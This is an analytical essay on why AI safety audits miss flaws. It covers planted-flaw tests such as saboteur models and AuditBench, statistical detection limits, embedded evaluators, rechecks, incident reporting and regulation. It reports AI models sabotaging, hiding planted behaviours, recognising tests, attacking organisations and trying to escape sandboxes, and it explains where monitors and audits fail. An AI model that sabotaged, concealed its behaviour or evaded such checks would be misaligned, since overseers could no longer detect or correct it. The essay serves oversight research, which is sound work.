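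The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but its summaries omitted these examples, which barely affected the average scores. Auditors who published only the averages could have cleared both models despite having transcripts in which the models stated their intention to do harm.

An audit that catches three saboteurs out of three could still have a true detection rate as low as 37%. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was an easy case because these saboteurs made no particular effort to avoid the audit. Deliberate sabotage of Anthropic also differs from the behaviour that Anthropic's audits missed before Claude models attacked real organisations.

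*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used far more models. The researchers planted each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, in four versions of a model, for a total of 56 models. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%.

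| Exercise | Who searched | Planted flaws found | Clean models accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Four teams, each studying the same model | By 3 of 4 teams | None included |
| UK AI Security Institute, first phase | One team, 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | One person with an automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| AuditBench, chat access | An AI agent | In 35.5% of runs | None included |
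| AuditBench, best tool | The same agent | In 58.0% of runs | None included |

### How the planting affects the result

AuditBench's detection rates depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest kind, which had learned from demonstrations and been trained more strongly not to confess. If an audit never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower a 20% chance of a flaw to 10.9% at the higher detection rate and 16.3% at the lower one. Nobody knows which rate would apply to a flaw that arose by accident in a new model, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audits on many kinds of model.

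In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. Mixing the quirk into a model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. It was harder still to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Detection rates measured on models with flaws planted in the usual way may therefore be too high.

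Auditing scores on planted flaws can also be too low, because careless planting can damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that another team had trained to follow a secret rule when giving yes-or-no answers. Some could no longer explain themselves, which made them harder to audit by asking questions. In a separate set of 19 models, one tool for reading internal activity worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. Wang and colleagues suggest checking that a model with a planted flaw still knows, converses and reasons much as it did, and recommend training methods that do less damage.

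A planted model may also be less wary of tests than the model it stands in for. Kaur points out that a detection rate measured on a known positive will be too high for a new model that behaves well because it recognises a test. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to notice audits, though they suggest doing so in future work, so their result is a better guide to how the audit handles careless models than wary ones.

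### Fake bombs at the airport

Airports have tested security officers with simulated threats for many years, on a scale no AI evaluator has approached. Officers rarely see a real bomb in an X-ray image, so many airports use software that inserts a recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. The officer learns at once whether they caught it. At many airports, EU rules require officers who catch too few to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

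Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that officers at one European airport caught 88% of projected threat images. In the same study, 51 officers rated 600 of the images for realism. After a correction for how the sample was chosen, 34% of the images had an object in an impossible position or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

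An officer could therefore learn to spot bad editing instead of bombs, and an AI auditor could likewise learn to spot signs that a flaw was planted instead of the flaw itself. The airport scores still seem to measure a real skill, because at a European airport they predicted how well officers detected real prohibited items that people tried to carry past them.

Covert tests can produce much worse results than planted images. Police Magazine (2007) reported that American officers missed fake bombs or bomb parts in 75% of 70 tests at Los Angeles and 60% of 75 tests at Chicago. These figures come from another country and an earlier period, and agents carried physical objects past the whole checkpoint. The gap therefore doesn't measure how far planted images exaggerate performance, but an organisation that relied on the images alone couldn't discover such a gap.

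Planting images to test how well people search also changes how they search. People who almost never find a threat become less likely to report one, and frequent planted threats counteract this. AI evaluators who see one clean model after another may have the same problem. If so, regularly planting flawed models would keep them alert as well as measure their skill, though their detection rate might fall if the planting stopped.

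### When the test fails its own check

Evaluators can decide in advance to count a result only if the test catches its known positives. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly, used such a rule. The researchers first ran their measure on a published model that was already misaligned. If it had flagged fewer than 15% of the answers, they would have stopped before spending money on further training, but it flagged 24%. It flagged none of 400 answers from an untouched model.

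*SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of methods that change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, holds that a negative result can't be interpreted until something has passed the same test. In its control study, three of the four combinations of model and behaviour passed, but none passed under more conservative assumptions. The three passes show that the test could be passed, but the failures under conservative assumptions suggest that it was close to its limits.

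A known positive can be faulty. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) checked which visual features influence programs that diagnose skin cancer. The researchers built control programs that should have responded mainly to one known feature, and wrote down beforehand how often the audit had to identify it. The audit failed all four times to identify a bluish-white veil, so it was invalid by their own rule. The controls had learned to respond more strongly to blood vessels and pigment, because these often appeared in the same images as the veil. After the researchers matched the training images to separate the features, all 16 new controls passed.

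Rules like these add a third verdict, "the test didn't work", to "flaw found" and "no flaw found". Without it, the failed melanoma audit might have looked like an ordinary set of results. But a developer could keep adjusting its controls until one passed, so evaluators should publish the failures too, as the melanoma researchers did.

### "No effect found" and "effect shown to be small"

Studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous need the same kind of check. Mayo and Spanos (2006) call treating a statistically insignificant difference as no difference the "fallacy of acceptance." Equivalence testing avoids this mistake. Researchers choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and conclude that the effect is small only if the data rule out anything larger. If only an increase in danger matters, they need to rule out large effects only in that direction. The test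 for an absent capability that required 299 clean trials applied this idea to a single success rate.

Suppose researchers ask two groups to complete a laboratory task, one with an AI model and one without. They decide that an improvement of 10 percentage points would matter. In each study below, 20% succeed without the model and 24% with it.

| People in each group | Improvement compatible with the data (90% interval) | Verdict |
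|---|---|---|
| 50 | −9.6 to +17.6 points | No effect found, but a large one remains possible |
| 500 | −0.3 to +8.3 points | No effect found, and any effect is below 10 points |
| 5,000 | +2.6 to +5.4 points | The model helps, but by less than 10 points |

A developer could report "no significant uplift" from both the first and second studies, but only the second supports the claim that the model does not help much. The third also supports that claim, even though it found a significant effect.

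Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. With 50 people in each group, a study would have about a 31% chance of detecting an improvement from 20% to 30%. With 500 in each group, the chance would be about 98%.

As with a capability threshold, researchers have to set the margin before anyone sees the data. They can do this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the plan in advance. Kaur proposes registering the harms to be tested, the rates the test should detect and the rule for the final decision. Then neither a developer nor a critic can change the standard to get the verdict they want after seeing the results. Kaur's template for reporting a clean result also includes the study's power and its detection and false alarm rates, with the known positive named. But in nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one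 harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration doesn't make the severity of a test easier to judge if researchers may depart from the plan when the data give them a good reason. Nobody knows how many such departures they would make if they repeated the study many times, so nobody knows the true error rate. The melanoma audit's researchers changed their controls after a failure, but they partly addressed this problem by disclosing the change and fixing the new design and pass mark before the runs that tested them. A reader can judge the second attempt by its own rules, while taking the first into account.

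The main drawback of an equivalence test is that it needs many participants. If the model makes no difference and 20% of people succeed either way, researchers need about 198 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that any improvement is below 10 percentage points. To show that it is below 5 points, they need about 792 in each group. A developer that can't recruit that many can still publish the range its smaller study supports and let readers decide whether an improvement of up to 17.6 points is small enough.

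## Rules on access, pay, reporting and liability

Planting flaws and setting pass marks in advance costs money and can produce unwelcome results, so few developers will keep doing it unless a rule or contract gives them a reason. Legislators, companies and evaluators have proposed many such rules. Some require a developer to pay for a search that could find problems, while others accept a statement that reports none.

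### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators belong to an outside organisation but work in a developer's offices and on its systems while it trains and uses its models. This reduces the asymmetry in access. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses too much. A model could sabotage its successor inside the company long before release. Many risks also depend on company procedures that nobody can check by questioning the model, such as whether monitors cover every place where staff use it.

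More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in September 2026. They want embedded evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. They also ask each company to admit several organisations with different views, let them speak directly to its board, and allow redactions only for a few purposes and a fixed period. They want funding to continue after an unflattering report.

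Access helps most when the evaluator has a definite claim to attack. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the work around verifying or falsifying the developer's own safety claims. For scheming, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
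2. Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never tried to during internal use.
4. The developer would detect reasoning about subversion.

The fourth claim is about the detection rate. Without it, "the model never tried" means only that nobody noticed an attempt.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks.

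The terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI show how a developer can admit evaluators and still limit what they find. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the embedded staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found a serious flaw only in one of those models, its public report could show no sign of it, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full version.

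Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

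The most useful term may be the right to describe these limits. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz. Readers who see these disclosures can then give a clean result less weight.

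There is little evidence yet on how much more embedded evaluators find. Embedding may also make evaluators too deferential. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had long stationed examiners inside large banks, and a 2009 review it commissioned from the finance professor David Beim found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may help with evaluators who hope to be hired but are less likely to stop evaluators from becoming friends with company staff.

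### Uninvited researchers

Legal safe harbours for good-faith testing reduce the burden of getting permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends them along with whistleblower protections. Computer security offers a partial model. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research into AI bias and trustworthiness, partly because the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' terms and account controls. A safe harbour for AI testing therefore has to protect researchers from losing their accounts as well as from legal action.

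Attackers could claim to be researchers, so a safe harbour usually requires researchers to report flaws privately first. A developer could abuse that condition by accepting the report and doing nothing. A publication deadline prevents this. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days before publishing. It reported in 2019 that makers had fixed more than 95% of the flaws within the deadline.

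Bounties pay outsiders only for finding a counterexample, so an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of how hard anyone looked. If an attempt costs a researcher $2,000 of their time, a $15,000 bounty is worth pursuing only for someone with at least a 13% chance of winning it. A criminal who expects to make $1 million from the same flaw would find the same attempt worthwhile with a 0.2% chance. An unclaimed bounty is therefore better evidence about casual attackers than about determined ones.

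Developers can weaken a bounty by defining eligible flaws narrowly or requiring winners to stay silent. Claimants can also abuse it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many poor reports written with AI. A small deposit, refunded for any serious report, would discourage poor reports but could also deter researchers with little money.

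### Pay, assignment and rechecks

Paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random prevents developers from rewarding a lenient evaluator with more work. In Gujarat, these two measures, together with rechecks and pay tied to accuracy, sharply reduced false pollution reports. Developers could still influence the system by helping to decide who qualifies for the pool. A flat fee also lets evaluators do cursory work, so somebody has to check it.

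Suppose an evaluator gains 50 by falsely clearing an unsafe model, and pays a penalty of 500 if a second team exposes the mistake. The second team rechecks 20% of evaluations and catches a false clearance with probability r. The false clearance doesn't pay if

0.20 × r × 500 > 50

which means that r must be more than 0.5. The recheck has to catch more than half of the false clearances it examines.

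That is achievable for a common flaw. But suppose the model does serious harm once in 10,000 runs, and the second team repeats the test with 1,000 runs. It will see the harm only 9.5% of the time, so the expected penalty is 9.5. Even if the team rechecked every evaluation, the expected penalty would be 47.6, still less than the gain. The team would need about 6,900 runs to have an even chance of seeing the harm, or about 690,000 if the harm occurred once in a million runs.

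A larger penalty could bankrupt a small evaluator. It would also punish bad luck, because careful evaluators miss some flaws too.

A better recheck examines the search itself. The second team can read the logs, confirm that the evaluator used the promised tools and budget, and see whether it found planted flaws. These checks can catch skipped work even when the model is safe. Suppose an evaluator saves 50 by skipping most of the search, the penalty for being caught is 100, and 2% of models have a flaw. A recheck that looks for missed flaws can expose at most 2% of skipped searches, so the expected penalty is at most 2. A recheck of the logs that detects skipped work 80% of the time raises the expected penalty to 80, which is more than the evaluator saves by skipping the work.

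American accounting has used this method since Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. Its inspectors read auditors' working papers to see whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinions. In 2023, they found at least one significant deficiency in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. Most of those companies' accounts may still have been correct, so checking only for wrong accounts could have missed most of the deficient audits.

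Some evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors that the board could inspect with auditors that it could not, because some foreign governments did not let its inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The comparison was not randomised, and countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways.

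Auditors have also gamed the inspections. In 2019, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, agreed to pay $50 million in a case involving staff who obtained leaked lists of the audits inspectors planned to check. They had reworked some of the papers before the inspectors arrived. An AI evaluator could do the same unless the second team picks its cases late and the logs record any later changes. The second team also needs the authority to criticise the search plan, because otherwise it could approve a badly designed search that followed every procedure.

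### Statements of "none found"

If a developer has to report only what it finds, outsiders can't tell a careful search from no search at all. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, cites a 2021 New York City law as a warning. The law requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its scope appears too narrow to have changed much. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found posted audits for only 18 and couldn't tell which of the others had broken the law.

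A rule can remove this ambiguity by requiring a statement at regular intervals even when there is nothing to report. With invented figures, an AI developer's statement might read:

> From July to September we searched 92% of our test transcripts and 40% of the transcripts from internal use. The search caught 46 of the 50 records that an outside team had planted. It found 212 failed attempts to leave a sandbox and no cases of access to an outside system. We could not search the logs of two contractors.

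If incidents are spread evenly through the transcripts and are as easy to spot as the planted records, the search would have found about 85% of incidents in tests and 37% in internal use. A regulator can also check each sentence. The developer could still repeat the same reassuring words every quarter or move risky work to the two contractors, so a regulator should repeat some of the searches and watch for growing gaps.

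Health officials use a similar system to certify that a region is free of polio. Clinics have to report regularly even if they have seen no cases. Polio can paralyse children, but so can several other conditions. A working surveillance system should find at least one case of paralysis from these other causes a year for every 100,000 children under 15. If a country with 10 million such children reported only five of these cases in a year, that would show its system wasn't working.

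AI developers could report a similar background rate. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one test, so a search of 10,000 such runs should find about 150 attempts, and a search that found none would probably be faulty.

Developers should give coverage figures for each part of the company as well as the total, because a good average can hide a gap. For example, by 2015 Nigeria had gone a year without a case of wild polio, and the World Health Organization removed it from the list of countries where the disease was endemic. In August 2016, officials found new cases in Borno, a state where the armed group Boko Haram had kept health workers out of many areas. Genetic tests suggested that the virus had circulated there undetected for about five years.

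### What nuclear inspectors certify

For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has reported on whether something is absent, in findings that governments argue over. Until the 1990s, its inspectors mainly checked that countries had not diverted the nuclear material they had declared. They regularly inspected Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha and found nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The earlier findings were correct, but they covered only the declared material.

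In 1997, the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that lets inspectors look for undeclared material. They can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. They can also take swabs to look for the tiny particles that enriching uranium leaves behind, which are hard to clean up.

The agency's conclusions now depend on this access. For countries without the protocol, it can conclude only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. For countries with the protocol, once it has finished a wider evaluation, it can first report that it found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" and then infer that *all* material remained in peaceful use.

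A right of access also lets inspectors report a government's refusal to grant it. In 1992, samples from North Korea didn't match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two sites that it suspected held nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. The agency could report this without first finding a bomb, and in 1993 it told the UN Security Council that it could not verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material.

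AI evaluators could adopt the same two levels of wording. A team that saw only the models and logs the developer selected would report on "declared" systems. To report on the whole company, it would need the right to choose other systems at short notice. Under its current terms, Transluce could report publicly only on declared systems.

The comparison with nuclear inspections has limits, because nuclear material is physical and inspectors can weigh it. A dangerous AI capability leaves no particles to detect, and a developer can copy a model in minutes. International law also backs nuclear inspectors, though a government can still turn them away, as North Korea did.

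### Near misses and logs

In December 1974, an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the mountain. They reported it to their company, but pilots at other airlines didn't hear about it.

The US aviation regulator set up a national system for such reports in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

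This system rewards people for speaking up before anyone is hurt. Pilots have sent in more than a million reports, and NASA has used them to warn airlines and airports of hazards. Better aircraft and navigation, among other things, also made flying much safer, so it is hard to measure how much the reports contributed. Some pilots probably file mainly to protect themselves. This does no harm if the reports are true, but it means the number of reports can't be used to measure how often mistakes happen.

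A near-miss reporting system for AI could cover failed sandbox escapes, misread alerts and monitors that stopped working. Both employees and companies would need protection, because either can hide a near miss. But a developer could try to gain immunity for a serious attack by reporting it promptly. One safeguard, based on the aviation rule, would be to exclude any event that harmed outsiders. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a collection of reports about AI agents could also leak private data or attract attackers, so whoever keeps it needs good security.

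Investigators also need records. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify which details of an agent's tool use or memory to record, and that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so a company that deleted its logs after six would have had no logs of it left. Recent amendments have delayed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

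Requiring developers to keep logs achieves little unless they must also search them. Anthropic already had the records of its incidents when it believed there were none. But a duty to search could lead developers to record less, so a rule has to specify what they must record, how long they must keep it and how often they must search it.

### Liability, insurance and default answers

Liability is meant to correct the asymmetry in timing by making a developer pay when a false clearance comes to light. It gives developers the clearest incentive to search for flaws when courts examine how they searched. Skipping the search would become expensive if a developer without records of a serious one had to prove that its model did not cause the harm. Companies could respond by producing thick files that show little real work, so courts would need experts who can judge whether a search was serious.

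An insurer has a reason to check the search before any harm occurs. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, sends engineers to inspect the boilers it insures. Boilers failed often enough for insurers to learn which inspections worked. Nobody has comparable claims data on AI catastrophes, and some insurers have preferred to stop covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, offered them exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

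The limit on a policy also affects whether an insurer will ask for a search. Suppose a search costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The search prevents $100 million of harm on average, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million saves only $1 million, so it won't ask for the search. Insurance can also reward ignorance, because an applicant usually has to disclose known problems. An insurer can avoid this by asking what the applicant did to look for them.

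Forecasts and bets raise a different problem, because a question such as "Will a model from this developer break into another company this year?" usually resolves to "no" if nobody reports such an event. In the earlier example, an incident had a 20% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 15% chance of coming to light, so a well-informed forecaster should give the question a probability of 3%. Anyone who reads this as the chance of an incident will underestimate that chance by a factor of almost seven.

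The organisers could instead commission an audit and settle the question by its result. If the audit would find 80% of incidents, the forecast rises to 16%. If no audit takes place, they should cancel the question and return the stakes. People who bet "yes" have a financial reason to look for evidence, but also to exaggerate or even cause an incident. Insiders who bet "no" gain from staying silent.

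Laws can also default to "no danger". Under a 1976 US law, a company could usually start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency did not object within 90 days. In 2016, Congress required the agency to decide whether each new chemical posed a risk, which ended approval by silence but slowed the process. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found that from 2017 to 2022 the agency finished fewer than a tenth of its reviews within 90 days. An AI law that required a decision in every case would need enough reviewers to avoid a similar backlog.

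### The law in December 2026

Current laws and proposals differ in how easily a developer can satisfy them with a clean statement.

| Rule | Status | Main demand | Does it reward searching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and report certain incidents | Weakly, because the developer designs the search |
| California's planned standards | Recommended | State baselines and independent testing at every stage | Yes, if the baselines cover the quality of the search |
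| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | In force | Test models, report serious incidents and admit official evaluators | Yes, if officials use their powers |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Hire an outside auditor by 31 December | Not by that deadline |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Yes, if approval depends on the search |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Undergo evaluations under a new regulator | Depends on the regulator's rules |
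| SAFE AI Act | Draft bill | Admit government evaluators | Yes, if the evaluators choose what to examine |

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarised SB 53's main parts as published frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the logic as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. This can produce useful evidence, but a developer that searches less has less to disclose. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer can truthfully say it found nothing after a poor search. The whistleblower protection may help more, because an employee can tell officials that the company did not search.

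California has begun to address this. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations under which the state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards. Developers would undergo independent testing during training as well as before release, and would have to report more kinds of incident. The state is also preparing to carry out two laws already signed by the governor, SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verifiers, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Independence standards are useful, but an independent auditor can still do cursory work.

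The EU's law comes closest to the nuclear inspectors' powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine a company that refuses access, even if nobody has proved that the company's model is dangerous. It is too early to judge how often the Commission will use these powers.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the September text of the White House accord asks an outside auditor to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This is a better idea than the accord's deadlines suggest, since the auditor would recheck the company's search for problems. But the company decides what these systems are intended to do, so an auditor could approve a weak monitor because it works as planned.

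In December, the White House announced that six companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company can meet the deadline by signing a contract. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, and the deadline will reward searching for problems only if those standards specify how well the controls must detect them.

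*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would put the most burden of proof on developers by requiring approval before release. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act that required independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to outsiders. Each bill leaves the regulator to decide much of what counts as an adequate search.

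### Cost, secrecy and scarce evaluators

The direct cost of these rules looks modest for the largest developers. Apollo's six people will spend a total of two person-years at OpenAI. At an assumed $400,000 per person-year, that is $800,000, a small fraction of what it costs to train a leading model. Delay could cost far more. A small company could struggle to pay even for the search. Putting heavier duties on larger developers reduces that problem but leaves a gap if a small developer builds a dangerous model.

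Secrecy is a stronger objection to full access, because an evaluator could leak a model's design or a way around its safeguards. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have secrets too. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train its model to pass them, which makes a good result weak evidence of safety.

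Apollo Research suggests that an outside evaluator could examine the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. This protects the developer, but gives readers another clean result they can't check. Evaluators could also publish how much they searched and how many planted flaws they found, since these figures reveal little about the model's design. A board or regulator could receive the remaining details, as Transluce has arranged with OpenAI.

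The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that even Apollo, METR and the US government's testing centre lack the time and access for rigorous tests. If each of the six companies in the White House accord wanted a year-round team the size of Apollo's, they would need 36 people with similar skills just to study scheming.

Apollo argues that outside organisations make efficient use of scarce experts because the same experts can work with several developers. But an organisation may also make the same mistake with each developer, as Irregular did with its four clients. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for several evaluators at each company, which would reduce this risk but require more people. Until more experts are available, regulators may get better evidence from thorough searches of a few randomly chosen models than from a cursory audit of every model.
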